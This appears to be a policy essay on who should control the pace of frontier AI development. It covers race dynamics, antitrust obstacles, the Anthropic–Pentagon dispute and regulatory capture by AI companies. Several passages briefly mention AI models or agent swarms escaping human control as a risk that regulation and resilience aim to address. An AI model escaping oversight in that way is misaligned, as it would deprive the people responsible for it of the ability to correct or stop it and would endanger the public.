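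Senior staff at several AI labs described something like this in their joint statement of July 2026, which acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Four days after Amodei's September essay, TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out that no company had said which model it would delay as a result. Anthropic's six-week training delay in November doesn't fit the game, in which no company ever slows down alone. But a company may have reasons to slow down that the table leaves out, such as recruiting researchers or fear of its own models.

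### Where real competition differs from the game

Real companies compete more than once, which can help them cooperate. Suppose each company paces until the other races, and then races forever. A company that races first gains one point now and loses one point in every later round. Pacing is then worthwhile if the company values each round more than half as much as the one before it. Rivals that expect to compete for a long time could therefore keep pacing without a government. Recursive self-improvement makes this harder, because a company that expects one big lead to decide the race has little reason to care about later rounds.

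The payoffs are also uncertain, and company leaders disagree about them. Suppose a leader thinks racing adds a 5% chance of a disaster in which the company would lose 10 points. The expected loss is half a point, which is less than the one point gained by racing, so the company races. A leader who puts the chance at 20% expects to lose two points and would pace even without a law. So the company that races will tend to be the one whose leader is least worried, whether or not that leader is right.

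Inspection without fines would sometimes be enough. If racing alone scored 2.5 instead of 4, perhaps because customers avoided a reckless company, each company would prefer to pace as long as it trusted the other to do the same. Embedded evaluators could provide the proof each would need of what its rival was doing. Nobody has measured which score is more realistic, but the enormous sums investors are putting into AI suggest that they expect a large reward for being first.

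Where a penalty is necessary, imperfect detection makes it less effective. A regulator that catches one violation in four must set penalties four times as high as one that catches every violation to keep the expected penalty the same. Training runs inside private data centres are hard for outsiders to see, so a law without inspectors might need fines too large for any court to impose.

The biggest difference is that American AI companies have foreign rivals. An American penalty doesn't apply to a Chinese developer, which could keep racing while the American companies slowed down.

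### Why antitrust law makes a joint slowdown difficult

The table would also describe a cartel if "pace" were replaced with "keep prices high", since both companies do well as long as neither undercuts the other. Antitrust law tries to keep companies competing because competition benefits customers. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, therefore forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to improve their products more slowly looks a lot like one.

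Concern for safety is a poor defence for agreements that restrict competition. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competing on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court answered that exempting dangerous goods and services from the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, would amount to repealing it.

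On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. As Huamani reports, they argue that the leaders' public exchange on 12 September was part of an illegal agreement to slow down, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want to represent subscribers nationwide. They may struggle to prove that public essays and social media posts amount to an agreement, since a company can legally decide on its own to copy a rival's announced policy.

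The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies jointly asking Congress for rules. But a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors. Agreeing to slow down together would reduce that disadvantage but could violate antitrust law. Governments can solve this problem by exempting such an agreement from antitrust law or by imposing the limit themselves, because companies that obey a statute aren't conspiring.

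Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Both could be right, because a company can admit evaluators on its own, but a shared limit on the pace of development requires an agreement. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the request to Congress and regulators as one for a broad exemption.

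Officials reacted badly to AI companies' requests for antitrust exemptions. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust enforcers, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for exemptions while lobbying for new regulations, according to Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse but also propose a structure for safety talks. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asked in its forum *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether existing law can already distinguish real safety cooperation from collusion.

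Companies can probably cooperate on common tests and shared warnings about flaws. Suspicion of a joint limit on progress is reasonable, because an antitrust exemption would let the companies choose the speed of development, and the public couldn't check whether they chose it for safety. A legal limit would solve the same problem while letting a public authority choose the speed.

### The power to compel

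The enforcement argument for government oversight is that a safety rule matters most when obeying it is expensive, which is also when a company most wants to drop it. A company can abandon its own policy or leave a private agreement. A government can search an office without permission, seize records or shut down a data centre, but an industry group can't, so serious rules need government enforcement.

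In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), the political communication scholar Dave Karpf criticizes Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors. He writes that supervisors sit inside banks only because the government requires it, and that without the threat of heavy fines "this sort of monitoring doesn’t work". Amodei's November proposal to require embedded evaluators by law answers much of that criticism.

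The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, Hassabis's model for AI, is probably the best example in favor of private oversight. It can fine stockbrokers and expel them, but expulsion is a serious threat because federal law requires most American brokerage firms to join. If no law required AI companies to join a similar private body, a company it expelled would keep training models.

Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the FTC, who argues that the agency could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for the harm their products cause. If she is right, part of the problem is that regulators are unwilling to use the powers they already have, which a new law may not fix.

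### Democratic consent

How much danger to accept for AI's benefits is partly a question of values, on which engineers have no special authority. People disagree about the answer, but everyone has to live with the same one, because nobody can opt out of a world with superintelligence. Democracies settle such questions through elected representatives, so the final say shouldn't belong to Amodei or Altman, whom voters can't remove.

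Karpf argues that a public authority should write the rules even if every executive means well. He thinks Amodei believes what he writes, though he doesn't extend the same trust to Altman or Musk. But he objects that Amodei puts his commercial ambitions ahead of his worry, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also objects that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company could revise them whenever they became inconvenient.

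Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already asked for binding government rules in June, and in the September essay he wrote that "society must have a say". Their real disagreement is about who writes the first draft of the rules. Amodei's company publishes legislative proposals and lobbies for them, while Karpf thinks it is a mistake to let the industry shape its own regulation at all. Industry influence is hard to avoid entirely while companies have most of the information, but legislators could at least demand competing drafts from people with no stake in the result.

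The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which campaigns for smaller government, objects to democratic control in *Democracy in Artificial Intelligence*. It argues that governments should decide as little as possible, because a public decision imposes one answer on everybody, while families, churches and businesses can each choose their own. This is a good reason to let people choose how they use a chatbot. It is a much weaker argument against limits on frontier development, because a company that chooses to race already imposes that choice on everybody.

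The argument from consent faces a harder problem, because American voters are a small minority of the people at risk from AI. It implies that people in other countries should also have a say, which no national regulator can give them.

### Do officials know enough?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central authorities lack the scattered knowledge that good economic decisions need. Amodei raises this objection to his own proposal, along with the Collingridge dilemma, which is that nobody can predict a technology's effects early on, and by the time they are clear, the technology is too widespread to control easily. AI makes both problems worse because it changes so quickly. An official could spend a year writing a test for a model that is obsolete by the time the test takes effect. Tech Policy Press' *The Age of AI Anxiety and the Hope of Democratic Resistance* concludes that AI is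 outpacing bureaucracies, which raises serious doubts about relying on government alone.

The pay gap makes it difficult for governments to catch up with AI companies. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He worries that outside evaluators paid a fifth as much as their colleagues at the company would soon apply to join it. The same would be true of civil servants.

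The best reply is that regulators don't need to be able to build what they regulate. An aviation inspector may not be able to design a better wing, but the manufacturer has to supply evidence that its wing is safe, and the inspector has to judge whether that evidence is good enough. A law can put the same burden of proof on AI companies. The licensed private testers in Amodei's proposals could do the technical work. Officials also have some experience already. Saunders says in *AIPolitics 15* that the American testing institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May.

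This reply works for narrow questions, such as whether a model can help someone build a weapon. It is weaker for loss of control, because even the companies can't yet test for that reliably. But if nobody knows how to tell whether a model is safe, that is hardly a reason to leave the decision to the people who would gain the most from approving it.

### What delay would cost

Slowing AI development could delay cures, and people would die waiting for them. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he has a personal reason to take delay seriously, because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Nobody can identify the patients an earlier cure would have saved, so the public seldom blames regulators for their deaths. It does blame regulators for disasters, which may make them too cautious.

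Whether delaying advanced AI would save lives depends heavily on the size of the risk, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent 8 million deaths a year. A one-year delay would result in 8 million more deaths, or 0.1% of the roughly 8 billion people alive. The delay would prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 0.1 percentage points, say from 3% to 2.8%.

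If the risk is 3%, as the AI experts estimated in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a year's delay would have to remove about a thirtieth of it to be worthwhile. If the risk is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimated, the delay would have to remove more than a quarter of it. Someone who agrees with Huang that there is no risk should oppose any delay.

Some safety rules cause no delay. LawAI, a research institute, argues for a strategy it calls "radical optionality", in which governments adopt policies that make AI meaningfully safer without significantly hindering innovation, so that they can act well later. Incident reporting would probably fit this strategy, but a long ban on training would not. Governments could also speed up the use of AI while slowing development of the most advanced models. Amodei wants faster drug approval, which now typically takes seven or eight years. If clinical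 trials are the main obstacle to new cures, a short delay to a model would delay cures by even less.

Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, defends waiting on democratic principle. He told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive", responding to the people's impulses. This is a good rule when the first accident is small enough to learn from, but it fails if the first serious accident is irreversible. Polls also already show large majorities for independent safety standards, so the public impulse Ball describes may already exist.

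### China may not be bound

If American rules slow American companies and China carries on, the world could get the same dangerous technology a little later, from a government that Americans trust less. In a speech at the United Nations in September, President Trump made winning the main issue: "Whoever wins ‘super intelligence’, wins" (quoted in Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*). On this view, even a well-designed rule is a mistake if it makes the country lose its lead.

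The objection is strong against a long slowdown by the United States alone, but weaker against a short one, because a country can give up part of its lead without losing all of it. Some rules would also help the United States compete. For example, Amodei's June proposal would require companies to protect their model weights from theft, making the weights harder for China to copy.

The objection also doesn't support leaving the decision to companies. The two-company table could also describe two countries, except that there is no world government to impose the penalty. Each country would need to see what the other was doing and have some way to respond, through inspections, limits on chip exports or treaties, which Anthropic and OpenAI can't sign.

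Talks are at an early stage. Saunders quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who said that the "two AI superpowers" would set up a protocol to keep AI models away from non-state actors. This suggests that the two governments can talk about AI, but both already want to keep dangerous models from terrorists. They would find it much harder to agree to slow down. One reason to try is that a model that escapes human control would threaten both countries, whoever built it.

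### Could a government abuse its control of AI?

A government that can block AI models can also use that power to threaten the companies that make them. It could delay a company's model because the company criticised the president, or approve one in exchange for help spying on opponents. Amodei warns that AI could also remove an old safeguard, because soldiers may refuse an unlawful order but an automated army of drones might obey it. In *Liberty by Design*, Fisher recommends designing AI governance on the assumption that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant.

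The dispute between Anthropic and the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the best test of this question so far. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

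The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026, the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide its services without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since using the Act implies that the company is essential to national security, while the label implies that it is a danger. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

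Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had used two different laws. On 27 August the court in California found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. The judge wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics". The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, mostly about a fear that Anthropic could access its models after delivery, which the company cannot do.

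In the second case, a federal appeals court in Washington ruled the other way on 25 September, upholding a separate designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a risk, Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. The designation covers the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

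Anthropic has asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The two decisions concern different laws and are less contradictory than they look. The department may choose its own suppliers, as the California judge accepted, and it understandably objects to a contractor deciding which military operations its product may support. The wider ban looks much more like punishment, and the appeals court's ruling does not reinstate it. But the two courts clearly disagree about how dangerous Anthropic's products are to the military.

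The fear of abuse is justified, but it doesn't follow that governments should stay out of AI development. The officials in this case needed no AI law because they used existing purchasing powers. TechSpot reports that in June, after a shutdown over security concerns, Anthropic needed an agreement with the administration before it could release its Fable and Mythos models. When no statute defines which models are too dangerous, officials and executives bargain case by case, and a company that has annoyed the president is in a weak position to bargain.

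A law could limit that discretion by naming the risks, requiring published evidence and giving the company a hearing before any penalty. Amodei's proposal includes some of this. It would limit the power to block to four risks and add protections against political favouritism. Courts are a slower remedy. Anthropic waited six months for its ruling in California, and by June the Pentagon had already completed about two-thirds of its move away from the company's technology, MeriTalk reported.

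The dispute also shows how little a company can do to restrain a government. Anthropic's limits on military use existed only in its contract, and it had no technical means to enforce them or to see what the department was doing. Hegseth told the company that plenty of other vendors had never raised such concerns. Anthropic held out and lost to competition, much as a company does in the two-company game. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would therefore have to come from Congress, although LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* warns that legislators can't foresee most of the choices involved in building and using such systems.

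### Reforming institutions instead of controlling the frontier

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) think both sides pay too much attention to the companies' models. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but argue that the speed of its effects will depend less on its capabilities than on how slowly people and organisations change. They criticise AI company leaders for ignoring such bottlenecks, and some of the industry's harshest critics for treating slower AI as the main way to keep people safe. They also reject the opposite approach, which treats today's professions and rules as fixed and makes technology fit around them.

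Kapoor and colleagues' main example is drug development, where optimists say that AI will soon cure nearly everything and sceptics answer that clinical trials take years. They accept the sceptics' point and ask how to make trials faster without making them less safe. They want similar reforms elsewhere, and they want society to be resilient, meaning able to absorb attacks and accidents when prevention fails. They see alignment as only one of many defences, and resilience as the most neglected.

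This position builds on an earlier essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which gives a reason to examine how AI performs in use as well as in testing. A regulator that tested only the model might have approved a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, because it seemed accurate in its maker's own tests. In hospitals, the tool missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

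Unlike any of the proposals for pacing, resilience also works against models that no American regulator controls. Better-defended computer networks would resist a Chinese model, a stolen one or a swarm of agents that escaped by accident. Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade* finds that the debate has many detailed plans for building and aligning AI but few for preparing society to absorb it.

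The position is weakest if AI improves faster than institutions can. Kapoor and colleagues report that expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents wrote in their first tests of open-ended research, which they take as a sign that agents can't yet do such research alone. But AI can greatly speed up research without writing a good paper by itself, and Amodei says it has been doing so since the summer. Hospitals and power companies would need years to strengthen their systems, and pacing could give them some of that time. The two approaches are therefore more compatible than the essay suggests.

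Resilience wouldn't remove the need for government either. A company that secures its network also protects everyone connected to it but bears the full cost, so companies left to themselves will tend to spend too little. Public authorities would have to provide much of the money and probably impose some requirements, though health departments and energy regulators would do more of this than a new AI agency.

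## Would rules requested by AI companies mainly benefit them?

A government that takes charge of frontier AI could end up protecting the companies it meant to restrain. This would be regulatory capture, in which a regulator or its rules come to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. David Sacks calls Amodei's November plan an obvious case of it.

### Why an industry might want regulation

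The theory goes back to 1971, when the Chicago economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that an industry usually obtains regulation for itself, and that the regulation is "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture", but economists have associated the idea with him ever since.

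According to Stigler, an industry with political influence often asks the government to keep out competitors, for example through licensing, rather than to give it money, because a subsidy would attract new firms that would share it. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines, had not allowed any new major carriers since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate trucking firms fell from 21,044 in 1944 to 15,923 in 1959, although freight traffic grew greatly and thousands of firms applied to enter.

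Voters outnumber airlines and truckers, but each voter has less reason to fight over regulation. Stigler estimated that limits on oil imports cost American consumers at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 for each of roughly 200 million people, too little for most of them to study oil policy or change their vote. The oil companies shared a benefit of about $2.5 billion, so they had a strong reason to hire lobbyists and fund campaigns.

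Such a rule can also have a respectable purpose. In the early 1930s every state limited the weight of trucks, partly to protect its roads. But Texas and Louisiana allowed only 7,000 pounds of cargo on trucks that served two or more railway stations, and 14,000 pounds on trucks that served one. The number of stations a truck serves doesn't change how much it damages the road, so the difference makes sense only as protection for the railways, which competed with trucks that served more than one station. Details that a rule's official purpose can't explain are therefore a good place to look for an industry's influence.

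Stigler also found that politics can favour small firms. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4% of the oil they processed, and the largest only 3.8%. He found that occupations whose members mostly worked for businesses were less likely to need a licence, since employers had a reason to resist licensing. Frontier AI has a few rich producers, as his theory requires, but many of their customers are also large companies, which would have good reason to oppose a rule that left them with three suppliers.

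### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined a US government body that reviewed costly regulations. He expected businesses to welcome his help, but some were afraid he would succeed. His 1983 paper *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained why, using the example of laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaign for these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, like them because their legal competitors have to shut. The two groups can support the same law without ever meeting.

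In AI, the Baptists would be people who fear extinction, and the bootlegger would be a large developer that hopes rules will drive out some smaller competitors. One chief executive could be both. But the theory explains how a rule wins support, not whether the rule is good. A Sunday closing law might reduce drunkenness even while it enriches bootleggers. One useful check is whether the Baptists still support a bill after reading the details. When a draft by Anthropic leaked in October 2026, many of them no longer supported the bill after reading it.

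### What would prove capture?

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, compare the usual evidence to a quarrel between a father and son shortly before the father's murder. The quarrel makes the son a suspect, but no court would convict him on that alone. They ask anyone who claims capture to do three things:

1. Say what policy would serve the public, in terms that evidence or argument could refute.
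2. Show that the actual policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

A benefit to a company doesn't prove regulatory capture, because a rule that serves the public can also suit some firms. The test for capture is very hard to pass. New Rambler Review's *What Is Regulatory Capture?* points out that even Carpenter and Moss doubt that any case passes it without controversy. So failing to prove capture is only weak evidence that an industry behaved well.

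Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a rule prevents $100 million of harm and costs $40 million, for a net benefit of $60 million. If lobbying weakens the rule so that it prevents only $80 million of harm at the same cost, the public still gains $40 million. This is weak capture, and the sensible response is to repair the rule. If the weakened rule prevents only $30 million of harm, the public loses $10 million and would be better off with no rule. This is strong capture, which they suspect is rare.

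By this standard, Sacks's claim of capture is premature because Congress has not passed Amodei's plan, so no policy has changed. He can fairly predict that the plan would lead to capture, and that prediction depends mostly on who would have to pay.

### Who could afford the rules?

Sacks, whom VandeHei and Allen quote, argues that Amodei's proposals create "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and small developers cannot. A fixed cost stays the same however large the company is.

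Suppose that testing, paperwork and outside evaluators cost every developer $20 million a year. That would be 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but twice the revenue of a start-up that takes in $10 million. The large company could sincerely support the rule and still gain if the start-up closed.

Some existing rules have favoured large firms over small ones. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) summarises the economist Sam Peltzman's findings that American banking reforms of 2010 led many smaller banks to leave the business, and that large drug companies cope with approval requirements far better than small ones. Yet Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, points out that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules, which big chains probably find easier to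 follow. The fixed costs of following rules hurt small firms in all these industries, but how much depends on the size of those costs relative to a small firm's income.

Legislators can change the result by exempting some developers, usually based on revenue or the computing power used in training. They measure this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. The table applies three possible thresholds to four invented companies.

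| Company | Cost without an exemption | Only above $500 million in revenue | Only above 10²⁵ FLOPs | Only above 10²⁶ FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large lab: $10 billion revenue, 10²⁷ FLOPs | 0.2% of revenue | Pays | Pays | Pays |
| Start-up: $10 million revenue, 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs | 200% of revenue | Exempt | Pays | Exempt |
| New lab: no revenue, billions from investors, 10²⁷ FLOPs | $20 million of investors' money | Exempt | Pays | Pays |
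| Biology company: $10 million revenue, 10²⁴ FLOPs | 200% of revenue | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt |

A revenue threshold protects start-ups, but it also exempts a well-funded new lab that has little revenue, even though its model may be as dangerous as a large lab's. A computing threshold covers that lab, but it also covers start-ups if it is set too low.

Sacks objects to the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs in the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October. He said it is about 100 times below the computing power used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A fixed threshold also covers smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the price halved every two years, to take another invented figure, a training run that costs $80 million today would cost $10 million in six years, and many more start-ups would exceed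 the threshold.

This is a good objection to a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, but not to regulating frontier developers. Sacks himself wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies" (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). California's SB 53 already uses a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Congress could also define the frontier relative to the largest current models, so the threshold rises as they grow.

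He also worries about the many small custom models that businesses build for their own use. If every version needed its own $1 million test, a firm with 50 versions would pay $50 million, while a lab with one family of models might pay for a single test. Legislators could avoid this by regulating the original model and covering customised versions only if the changes required a lot of computing or added a dangerous ability.

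According to Kahn, Amodei responded to the charge of regulatory capture in August by saying that Anthropic tries to make proposals that slow frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He also said that many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget. His proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days fits that description, because developers below the frontier could use the time to catch up. But Anthropic's main rivals would have to wait too, so it would lose little ground to them.

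Every exemption leaves some risk uncovered. The biology company in the table is exempt under all three thresholds, although a small model trained on dangerous biological data might help someone make a weapon. VandeHei and Allen mention the related danger of models that anyone can download and customise until few guardrails remain. Training methods also improve, so a future model below the threshold could match today's dangerous models. A short public screening test would reduce the problem. If it cost $50,000, the biology company would spend 0.5% of its revenue, and it would go through the full $20 million process only if the result was worrying.

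### What the companies asked lawmakers for

From 2022 to 2025, AI companies mostly lobbied against strict rules, though they differed a good deal. If they wanted rules in order to exclude competitors, we would expect them to have lobbied for strict ones.

OpenAI lobbied the European Union in 2022, while the EU was writing the AI Act, its main law on AI. In a paper that Time magazine published in June 2023, the company argued that general-purpose models such as GPT-3 were not in themselves high-risk systems. The high-risk label would have brought much heavier duties. By then, Altman was touring the world and calling for AI regulation. The version of the Act that the European Parliament approved that month did not treat all general-purpose models as high-risk. If the stricter version would have served the public better, this meets two parts of Carpenter and Moss's test, because OpenAI acted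 and the text changed in its favor. However, Time did not show that OpenAI caused the change, and other companies had also asked for it.

AI companies had a chance to support binding rules in 2024, when California considered SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophe. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should be federal, which was consistent with Altman's request to the Senate a year earlier. But Congress was not close to passing a federal law, so in practice OpenAI's position meant having no law. Anthropic asked California to narrow the state's power to act before a disaster had happened, and got much of what it wanted. Amodei then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Musk also supported the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

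In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder successor, and Newsom signed it. OpenAI had asked him to let companies meet state requirements by following European or federal arrangements. SB 53 required little change from Anthropic, because it mostly called for disclosures that the company already made. But the bill could also do little to hold back start-ups, since it hardly affected them. Sacks responded that October by accusing Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blaming it for a "state regulatory frenzy" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing", The Decoder reported.

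Clark had made an objection much like Sacks's a few months earlier, when New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, another frontier safety bill, in June 2025. He worried that it could burden smaller companies. In December, Governor Kathy Hochul signed a version closer to SB 53, and both OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed it. Clark's objection is hard to reconcile with a plan to crush small rivals, but it would also suit a large company that wanted a weaker bill.

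The companies have also disagreed about whether federal law should override state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to shield AI developers from state rules. Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to block state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1. Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported that by October he was defending Anthropic's support for regulation while the company called for a national standard. A strong national standard protects people in every state, but a weak one that cancels stronger state laws leaves some people with less protection.

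### Anthropic's leaked bill

The best evidence on Anthropic's private lobbying is a confidential draft bill that it had been showing to members of Congress and that Politico obtained in October 2026. The bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that the bill would have overridden some state laws. Developers could have paid their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

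An official who shared Amodei's fear of a runaway group of agents within six to twelve months would have trouble proving to a judge that the disaster was "imminent". By the time the official could prove it, the company might have finished the model and used it to build another.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged Anthropic's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. He thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it is under current law. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, some safety campaigners were "viscerally angry", and Anthropic promised changes. The company had first defended the draft as "sensible policies" it had advocated since June.

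After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had good reason to worry that an official could abuse the power to block a model. That concern could explain why it wanted to require strong evidence and a fair hearing, but it is a poor explanation for overriding state laws or letting developers pay their evaluators.

Sacks thinks the bill covers too many companies, and Hashim thinks it does too little to stop a dangerous model. Both can be right, and a large developer might like that combination, because it would mean paperwork for many competitors and a blocking power that officials could rarely use. Amodei moved away from that combination in his November essay, which applies the five principles only to companies at or near the frontier and lets states go further in most areas. Publication improved the proposal, whether he listened to his critics or had no choice after the leak.

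### Campaign spending in 2026

AI groups put tens of millions of dollars into the 2026 elections, according to *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (Terpstra, 2026). Most of it went through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest network, Leading the Future, drew much of its money from investors in OpenAI and an OpenAI executive. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was among its first backers. Stan (2026) wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. The main opposing network, Public First (unrelated to the polling firm of the same name), supports safety rules. It isn't independent of the industry either, because Anthropic gave $20 million to one of its groups in February.

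The two networks together spent $50.7 million in the primaries, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's analysis of official records. About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in New York. He lost in June. This doesn't prove that the spending caused his defeat, because both sides spent and his opponent might have won anyway, but lawmakers elsewhere who are considering AI bills will have noticed it.

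Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election. It had spent $7.4 million by 26 October, although it had reported $34 million in cash. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI groups changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most of the Republicans these groups backed lost in November. Candidates lose for many reasons, so the results are weak evidence of how voters weighed AI, but they do show that spending doesn't guarantee a rich industry the legislature it wants.

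Stigler's theory applies best when the public isn't paying attention and the industry agrees on what it wants. In 2026 the public was paying attention, and AI companies were funding both sides. Brockman's actions are the hardest to reconcile. He backed a network that opposed the politician who wrote a state safety law, but on 30 November he co-wrote a memo that called for limits on superintelligence. He may want federal limits and no state ones, though New York voters have so far seen only his opposition.

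### Three kinds of capture

Moss and Carpenter's *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention* distinguishes three kinds of capture: entry-barrier, corrosive and cultural. A remedy for one can make another worse.

Sacks alleges entry-barrier capture, in which incumbents obtain rules that keep competitors out. The evidence for this in AI is thin. The best example is the threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs, but most of the laws that Anthropic supported spared small developers, and most large developers fought strict rules when they had the chance. Legislators can guard against capture with thresholds that rise with the frontier, cheap screening tests and public funding for the tests that small firms need. They should also review the exemptions regularly, since small models that are harmless today may have dangerous successors.

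In corrosive capture, an industry weakens a rule or stops it from passing. Moss and Carpenter think this is now probably far more common than the building of entry barriers, and the record in AI fits their view. OpenAI's work on the EU AI Act, the opposition to SB 1047, the campaign against Bores and parts of Anthropic's draft all pushed towards weaker rules. None of these cases clearly passes the strict test, because nobody has shown how much the lobbying changed the outcome. Still, the evidence for corrosive capture is much better than the evidence for entry barriers. Legislators can make it harder to weaken rules quietly by publishing drafts and naming who proposed them, letting states exceed the federal minimum, and allowing outsiders to challenge a regulator in court when it fails to act. Journalists can also help, as they did with the leaked bill.

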